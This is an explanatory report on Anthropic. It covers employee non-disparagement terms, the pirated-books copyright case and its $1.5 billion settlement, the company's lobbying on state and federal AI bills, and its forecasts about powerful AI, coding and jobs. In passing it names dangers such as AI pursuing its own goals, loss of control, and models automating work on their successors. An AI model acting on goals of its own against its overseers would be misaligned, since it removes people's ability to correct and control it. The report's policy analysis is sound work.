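Employees can warn the public only if they are free to talk. In 2024 OpenAI faced an outcry over exit agreements that let it threaten to take back shares former staff had already earned if they criticised the company. That July, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on an online forum that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said that the company had never tied them to earned shares, that it had begun removing them in June, and that people who had signed were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. He admitted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's, but it began removing them only after the outcry over OpenAI's.

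Some employees have since resigned publicly. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards, left in February 2026 with an open letter saying that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, but he didn't name a decision he thought was wrong.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race towards AI that improves itself. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter by amuseonx that is hostile to his cause, says the posts had more than 123 million views within a day. It argues that an existing network of campaigners spread the message, and that Coxon revealed no document or hidden incident. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet."

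That answer makes his warning more credible in one respect, because he could have got more attention by accusing his former employer of something worse. It also limits what anyone can infer from his resignation about Anthropic's conduct up to then. Coxon was predicting what competition would do to the company, the same worry Andy Matuschak raised about the founding argument in 2023.

Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's first post, Hubinger, by then a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, endorsed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. At many companies a senior employee who wrote that two months before a stock market listing would have been in trouble, but Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when the newsletter described the episode. Anthropic's staff can evidently say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. They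 haven't yet had to show whether enough of them would refuse to work on a model they thought was too dangerous to release.

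## The pirated books and the copyright lawsuits

Anthropic trains Claude partly on books, and for its first three years it got most of its books from pirate websites. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the company in San Francisco. Their case, Bartz v. Anthropic, led to the first substantive decision on how American copyright law applies to generative AI, according to the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*. It also led to the largest copyright class settlement in history.

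### Seven million downloads

The best account of what Anthropic did is the *Order on Fair Use*, which Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 23 June 2025. He was deciding whether Anthropic could win without a trial, so he had to give the authors suing the company the benefit of the doubt. No jury has tested his account, but much of it rests on Anthropic's own documents.

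| Date | Pirate library | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3 | 196,640 |
| June 2021 | Library Genesis (LibGen) | At least 5 million |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) | At least 2 million |

Benjamin Mann downloaded the first two collections, knowing both were pirated. He took Books3 within weeks of the company's founding. Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic downloaded the third collection in the summer when it finished the chatbot that it then held back for safety testing.

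Anthropic kept the files in a "research library" and planned to store them forever. Its engineers picked batches of books to train different models. The company became convinced that using books was the cheapest way to build a world-class model. It later became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", but it didn't delete them.

### Project Panama

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world". That spring he sent major publishers an email or two about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached a deal if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon signed one with a major publisher.

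Instead, Turvey's team bought millions of printed books in bulk, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw away the paper. In January 2026 The Washington Post reported, from newly unsealed court filings, that Anthropic called this Project Panama and that staff had written in a planning document that they didn't want anyone to know about it.

### What Alsup decided

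Fair use is a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors, and Alsup applied them separately to three things Anthropic had done. This table shows which way he thought each factor pointed:

| Factor | Training on books | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Nature of the work | Unfair | Slightly unfair | Unfair |
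| Amount copied | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Effect on the market | Fair | Neutral | Unfair |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Training involves a great deal of copying:

1. Engineers copy the chosen books from the library into a training set.
2. Software strips out page numbers and other repeated text, which creates a second copy.
3. The software converts that copy into tokens, and the training process copies the tokens again and again.
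4. The finished model keeps compressed copies of the books, according to the authors. Alsup assumed that they were right.

He still found the use "exceedingly transformative", because Anthropic had turned the books into a tool for producing new text. He compared the model to a person who reads widely and then writes, and reasoned that people may have to pay for a book but shouldn't have to pay each time they remember it. The authors never claimed that Claude had given users copies of their work. Anthropic ran filters to prevent that, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if Claude's answers had infringed.

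The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He accepted that a market for AI training licences might develop, but held that copyright law didn't entitle authors to it, which was probably the part of the ruling that cost them the most money.

In a case against Meta two days later, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He thought a flood of machine-written books could cause the kind of harm that copyright law recognises. Meta won anyway, because the writers suing it had presented too little evidence of that harm.

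Alsup allowed the scanning on the narrower ground that Anthropic owned each printed book, destroyed it and kept one digital copy in its place, so the number of copies didn't grow. The scans saved space and were searchable, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had seen them. This reasoning would have been weaker if Anthropic had kept the paper books.

Anthropic argued that the pirated copies were fair use too, because it had wanted them for training. Alsup disagreed, noting that the company hadn't trained on every book it downloaded and had kept books even after deciding never to train on them. He concluded that it had built a permanent general library, which was a separate use from training, and that the pirated copies replaced ones it could have bought. Anthropic's own side had told him at a hearing that people can't take any textbook they like by claiming a research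 purpose, since that would destroy academic publishing.

He doubted that pirating books that were on sale could ever be fair use, even if a company used them only for training and deleted them at once. But *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, notes that he didn't need to settle that point.

The claims over the pirated books still had to go to trial because only Anthropic had asked for a ruling without one. Alsup could refuse to clear the company, but a trial would have to establish the damages and whether Anthropic had broken the law wilfully.

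### Why Anthropic settled

Soon afterwards Alsup let the three authors represent other copyright owners whose books were in LibGen or PiLiMi. The final list contained 482,460 works. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The owner must also have registered it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

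These rules and the many duplicates explain how seven million copies became fewer than half a million works. Registration matters because American law generally allows statutory damages only for works that the owner registered in time, and those damages don't require proof of loss. Several Italian publishers objected that the settlement left out their books. They can still sue, but for unregistered books they would have to prove what the piracy cost them.

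The law sets a range for statutory damages per work:

| Basis | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96.5 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | About $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The minimum for innocent infringement was unlikely to apply because Mann knew the books were pirated. If Anthropic lost, it would probably have had to pay at least $362 million. The maximum was more than the company's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion.

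Suppose a jury would award either the ordinary minimum or the wilful maximum, and let $q$ be the chance of the maximum. The average cost of a loss, in billions of dollars, is

$72.4q + 0.36(1-q)$

This is more than $1.5 billion if $q$ is above about 1.6 per cent. A real jury could have chosen anything in between, and Anthropic had some chance of winning. But Anthropic was raising money, so it had good reason to pay extra to avoid a small risk of ruin.

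The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to let it challenge the class action, and if the authors had lost that challenge, most class members could have been left with nothing. Courts have also worried that multiplying statutory damages across a huge class can produce an unconstitutionally large award, so a verdict of many billions of dollars might not have survived an appeal.

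### The terms and the payments

The two sides agreed to settle in late August 2025. On 8 September, Alsup refused to approve the settlement because he wanted clearer plans for finding the authors and dividing the money, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025). He gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a judge of the same court, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

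By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. Only 350 had validly opted out by the deadline, withdrawing 1,802 works. Some objectors wanted more money, and one asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models. Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections but cut the lawyers' fees. The lawyers had first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million, and she awarded them $101.6 million. The reduction from $187.5 million comes to about $195 for each work claimed by April.

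Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement covers only what the company did with the listed books before 25 August 2025. It does not license future training, and authors can still sue over anything Claude writes.

The company is paying in four instalments: $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval and two payments of $450 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the first $450 million payment on 19 August. That brings the total paid to $1.05 billion, or 70 per cent of the settlement.

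Authors began receiving their share in the week of 23 November 2026. The first payment was $2,203.56 per work for nearly 450,000 works, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). The novelist Courtney Milan, one of the first to report being paid, expects the rest early in 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). Anthropic's last instalment is due by 25 September 2027.

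An author and publisher split the settlement money equally by default, except for educational works. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, is giving its share to the writers, according to Wargamer's *Wizards of the Coast shares AI copyright settlement money with D&D's authors* (2026).

The settlement equalled about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and about eight days of revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate.

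### The other lawsuits

Anthropic still faces many other claims. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026) lists the main ones from the company's prospectus:

| Who is suing | Filed | Main claim | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music publishers, including Universal, Sony and Warner Chappell | January to October 2026 | Anthropic copied lyrics and compositions for training, and Claude reproduces them | Early stages |
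| Authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement | Various dates | Anthropic infringed copyright and removed copyright information | Unresolved |
| Canadian authors and news publishers (four cases) | Two of them in July and October 2026 | Anthropic copied books and journalism | Unresolved |
| Reddit | June 2025 | Anthropic took users' posts against the site's terms | Narrowed in September 2026 |

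Anthropic disputes the claims and hasn't estimated what they could cost. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO first sued over song lyrics in October 2023. In January 2026 they filed a second suit over more than 20,000 songs, seeking more than $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* (2026). That amounts to $150,000 a song, the maximum for wilful infringement. The publishers brought the second suit partly because of what they learned from Bartz about the pirate downloads, and they named Amodei and Mann as defendants alongside the company. By June a court had dismissed a claim of vicarious liability (responsibility for other people's infringement), but a claim about how Anthropic acquired its data remained, according to AI Musicpreneur (2026).

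The authors who opted out are a smaller threat. Even at the wilful maximum, their 1,802 works would cost Anthropic about $270 million.

Reddit's case is different because it no longer depends on who owns the posts. The court left in place claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so Alsup's ruling on training is of little direct help to Anthropic against those claims.

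### Lawbreaking and the change of course

Critics can say that Anthropic broke the law to get ahead while presenting itself as the responsible developer. The evidence about the downloads is strong. Alsup wrote that anyone who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop", and Anthropic accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it had acted in bad faith. The settlement comes to about $214 per downloaded copy, far more than a used paperback costs, so piracy didn't save the company money in the end. But it gave a small start-up a vast library about three years before it began buying books in bulk.

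It is less clear how much the pirated books helped Claude. The Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) described them in its headline as "used to train Claude". In the settlement, however, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained models on parts of both collections. Anthropic's statement and Alsup's finding can both be true if those models were never released commercially, but then Anthropic's defence that it needed the downloads for training looks odd. Its statement also leaves out Books3. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of its training data during the case and later took it back.

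Anthropic's defenders can reply that it began buying books without a court order and then won on the question of training, which mattered most to the industry. It hired Turvey six months before the authors sued and 16 months before the ruling. Its motives were probably more legal than moral, since the music publishers had already sued it and The New York Times had sued OpenAI. It also kept the pirated files after the purchases began. Alsup wrote that buying a book later wouldn't excuse the theft, though it might reduce the damages.

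The ruling on training was a limited victory for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) called it a win for the AI industry, but it doesn't bind other courts, as Silicon Canals (2026) points out, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled. Alsup also relied heavily on the fact that the authors hadn't complained about Claude's answers, whereas the music publishers have.

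## State AI bills and federal preemption

Congress has passed no general law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so several states have written their own. Their bills mostly use four tools. They require developers to publish a safety plan explaining how they test their models for dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents to the state. Some bills also require developers to hire outside auditors, and some make them share liability for a disaster that someone else causes with their model.

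Federal preemption means Congress overrides state laws like these. A federal law can set a floor, which states can go beyond, or a ceiling, which they can't. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours. Developers would have to meet New York's deadline under a floor, but could ignore it under a ceiling. Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules would hurt innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The danger is that Congress removes the state rules and puts little in their place.

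### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance, and the state could sue for large penalties before anyone had been hurt.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told a California Assembly committee that it didn't support the bill, but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. It wanted the state to require safety plans without dictating their contents. Under its proposal, before a catastrophe the state could only punish a developer for lying about its plan or not having one, or step in if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the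 liability.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. The argument was reasonable in 2024, but liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic was then worth about $18 billion, and a bad enough attack could cost far more.

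The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the version that left the committee in August:

| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though another state agency got some of its powers |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm | Mostly adopted, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count in liability cases | Adopted |
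| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Drop the rule that cloud companies check their customers' identities | Rejected |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Rejected |

On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He believed its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said the company wasn't certain. He still worried about vague rules for the yearly outside audits. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

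Critics say that Anthropic weakened SB 1047, and the letters show that it tried to and largely succeeded. Wiener credited the company with some of the amendments. Anthropic had told lawmakers that its changes could broaden support for the bill, but they didn't broaden it much. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote in a letter that the amended bill still had "substantial problems". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the venture capital industry. The NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned that the bill could stifle innovation. Anthropic's letter to Newsom was more favourable than anything those companies sent, so it's hard to blame Anthropic for the veto.

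### The ten-year ban and SB 53

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article that June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to an Ars Technica report on the article. But he didn't object to preemption in principle, and he proposed a federal transparency standard that could replace the state laws once it existed.

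Some of his critics wanted much the same federal standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote in a tweet, quoted by Reason, that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and sometimes criminal penalties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July. That November, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025). After that attempt failed too, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

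Meanwhile, Wiener had written a milder bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish test results when they release a model, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. The law requires no outside audits, creates no new liability for catastrophes and gives the state no power to block a model. It closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including the 15-day reporting deadline.

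In an October 2026 reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "argued for a stronger version of SB53 than was ultimately passed" and wasn't the "limiting factor". The public record only partly supports this. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules. But an earlier version of SB 53 had required outside audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement days before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the company didn't publicly ask for it back, though it may have done so privately. Amodei's claim that Anthropic wasn't the limiting factor is easier to believe, because other companies were lobbying for less regulation.

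Anthropic's response to SB 53 also showed how little a law can achieve if companies decide what goes in their own plans. To comply, Anthropic wrote a frontier compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that the framework was weaker than the policy and contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

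### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said at the time that the company had no official position, but that the bill seemed too broad and its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and signed it in December. The law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic welcomed the signed version, and Amodei later listed RAISE among the laws the company had helped to pass. That may be true of the final law, but Anthropic was at best lukewarm about the stronger bill the legislature passed.

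Amodei also listed Illinois's SB 315, which adds the outside audits that California had dropped. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic now seems willing to accept state rules that cost more to follow than a requirement to publish a plan, even where its competitors aren't.

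### Political money and the charge of self-interest

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group run by former members of Congress from both parties that supports candidates from either party who favour AI safeguards. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That fund raised $125 million in 2025, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The gift was about half a day's revenue for Anthropic at the time, so the political risk probably mattered more than the money.

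David Sacks, a venture investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued that rules should spare smaller developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he complained that calling for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture.

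The revenue threshold is a good answer to concerns about start-ups, but a weaker one to concerns about mid-sized rivals. If compliance cost every covered developer $20 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.03 per cent for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. Rules that let regulators restrict access to a released model would also be especially hard on companies that publish their models' weights, which can't take back copies already downloaded. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. So the rules could help Anthropic even if it supports them for safety reasons.

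### From disclosure to the power to block

Amodei had suggested in his letter to Newsom that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. He asked for them 22 months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Anthropic had backed disclosure laws because the dangers were too uncertain for more precise rules, and that Claude Mythos Preview had since proved that AI could threaten national security. The change was therefore not a complete reversal, but he was now asking for government action before any harm occurs, which Anthropic had resisted in SB 1047.

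Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would examine each developer's models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and publish its conclusions. A government agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

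Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One would let the agency act only through the courts. Another would bar it from relying on its own assessment of risk. If officials thought a model was dangerous but the developer and a qualified evaluator had both called it safe, the agency couldn't act, so much would depend on the evaluator's independence.

Anthropic wrote that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal regime, and even then only narrowly. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI described preemption in far more detail than the tests and thresholds that would make federal rules work.

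### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. The bill required the judge to consider the harm of blocking the model but didn't mention the harm of failing to block it. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

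The table shows how Anthropic's position changed over five months. The last column describes Amodei's essay of 30 November.

| Issue | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Suggests exploring a licensing system | Can certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Blocking a model | By an agency or through a court | Only through a court | By regulators, who could also block training and internal use |
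| State laws | Overridden narrowly, and only by rigorous federal rules | Overridden on frontier safety | Free to go further in most areas |

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would also override state frontier laws. In comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways. The draft gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and weakened their power to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want those limits if they didn't trust the president to use the powers fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after its dispute with the Pentagon that year. Bullock also thought the draft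 gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise it.

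Cimino's explanation is only partly convincing. The framework did offer the court route, but Anthropic had also written that states should keep their powers unless federal rules were at least as strong as its strongest proposals. The draft didn't meet that condition.

### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI and Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, give the main details:

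1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and could stage cyberattacks to see how well a company protects its weights.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with employee-like access, much as supervisors do in large banks.
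4. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't propose specific thresholds.

He also wrote, according to Mowshowitz, that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This position on preemption is far stricter than the draft Anthropic had circulated weeks earlier.

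The waiting period is meant to interrupt a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. If a company finished a much more capable model every six months, it would have to do its capability research with an older one for about a third to half of the time. Research would continue, but with less help from the newest AI. This would probably cost Anthropic more than most rivals, since it says Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI development work. That makes the proposal hard to explain as an attempt to hurt competitors. (Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts only 14 days, as Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports.)

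Enforcing the wait would be difficult. Regulators would have to decide what counts as "much more capable" and what counts as safety work, even though the same automated researchers can work on either safety or capabilities. Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He points out that the major developers already test their models, and that a legal duty to test achieves little unless a bad result has consequences.

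A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Brockman wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, which is close to Amodei's fifth principle. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and some safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Any bill they passed would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

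## Forecasts of powerful AI and research on jobs

Amodei's proposals to Congress and Anthropic's founding argument both rest on the assumption that very capable AI is close. He and Anthropic have been giving dates for its arrival since 2024. A few of those dates have passed, so readers can now check some of the forecasts.

### Dates for powerful AI

In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on what AI could do for health, poverty and peace. He used "powerful AI" to mean a model that

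- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields,
- can do anything a person can do through a computer, including running laboratory equipment,
- can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and
- can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Anthropic described something very similar in its listing prospectus.

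| Date | Where | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "Machines of Loving Grace" | "As early as 2026", though it could take "much longer" |
| February 2025 | Amodei's statement on the Paris AI summit | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's advice to the White House | "Late 2026 or early 2027" |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | "As little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" |
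| October 2026 | Prospectus | "Widely available within a few years" |

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* interpreted the phrase "much longer" in Amodei's essay as an admission that he had no clear timeline. Five months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by early 2027 and cited the essay as the source, although the essay had said only that this was possible.

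The prospectus wording, as reported in Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*, is the vaguest. Wide availability is a later milestone than a first working system. Anthropic also had good reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

None of these forecasts has clearly failed. But in October 2026 Anthropic was still describing powerful AI as something in the future, and the earliest date Amodei considered possible slipped by about a year in the 15 months between his two essays. Some parts of the definition are closer to being met than others. Claude agents have already worked for up to 48 hours on alignment research, but there is no agreed test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

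In January 2026 Amodei also wrote that AI might be building its own successors within one to two years. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it.

Amodei sorted the dangers into five classes: AI that pursues its own goals, people using it to cause destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects such as unhealthy dependence on AI. The prospectus covers the first four.

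### The forecast about code

Amodei made his most testable forecast in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. That set deadlines of September 2025 and March 2026. He didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic.

AI was writing far less than 90 per cent of most programmers' code by then. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, at the end of 2024. Google, which makes AI coding tools and uses them heavily, estimated that AI wrote about half of its code in early 2026.

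In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted that it had come true even at Anthropic. The company's later figures don't quite settle the argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, but didn't explain how this was measured. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May. The two figures probably measure different things, so the share didn't necessarily fall.

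Anthropic also said that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, when people still wrote nearly all of it. If that means eight times as much per engineer, and Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent, then each engineer was still writing

0.2 × 8 = 1.6

times as much code without Claude as before. This is hard to believe of a company where, according to Amodei, some of the best engineers were handing over almost all their coding. For the human contribution merely to have stayed level, Claude's share must have been 87.5 per cent. The forecast was therefore probably close to right for Anthropic by May 2026, about eight months late, and wrong for the industry as a whole.

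Even a correct figure would exaggerate how much of the job AI does, because people still decide what to build and check the results, and more code isn't necessarily better.

### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast can't be proven wrong before then.

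His wording has also varied. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported him as saying that AI could "wipe out" the jobs. In his January 2026 essay he wrote that it could "displace" them, and later in the same essay he described them as being "disrupted". A law firm that gives its junior lawyers different work has disrupted their jobs without removing any. If half of entry-level jobs have changed beyond recognition by 2030 but still exist, the forecast will be right in its loosest version but not in the one that made headlines.

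Economists often object that automation makes work cheaper, which leads customers to want more of it. Suppose AI takes over a share $a$ of the work in some job, and customers then want $D$ times as much of what those workers produce. Ignoring the work of supervising the AI, the number of jobs changes by a factor of

$D(1-a)$

If AI does half the work and demand doubles, nobody loses a job. If AI does three-quarters of the work and demand doubles, half the jobs are lost. If AI does 90 per cent, demand has to grow tenfold to keep every job.

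Amodei accepts this reasoning for earlier technologies. He expects AI to be different partly because developers find out what a model can't do and train the next one to do it, so the share of work left for people keeps shrinking. Displaced workers also usually move to similar jobs, but AI may be learning those jobs at the same time. For example, a junior analyst can't switch to consulting or law if AI is good at all three.

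His critics reply that companies will adopt AI slowly. He agrees that some will take years, which is why he gave a range of up to five years, but he thinks start-ups will overtake companies that wait. He is less sure about work where people value human contact. None of this rules out an eventual recovery. He wrote in January that AI probably wasn't displacing jobs yet.

### How the Economic Index works

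Anthropic set up the Economic Index in February 2025 to track what people use Claude for. A typical edition works like this:

1. Anthropic takes a random sample of about a million conversations.
2. Claude matches each one to a job task in O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into thousands of tasks. Anthropic's researchers see totals, not the conversations.
3. Claude also decides whether the conversation is automation, in which the user hands over the task, or augmentation, in which the user works with Claude by refining a draft, learning something or asking for a check.
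4. The researchers add up the results by occupation.

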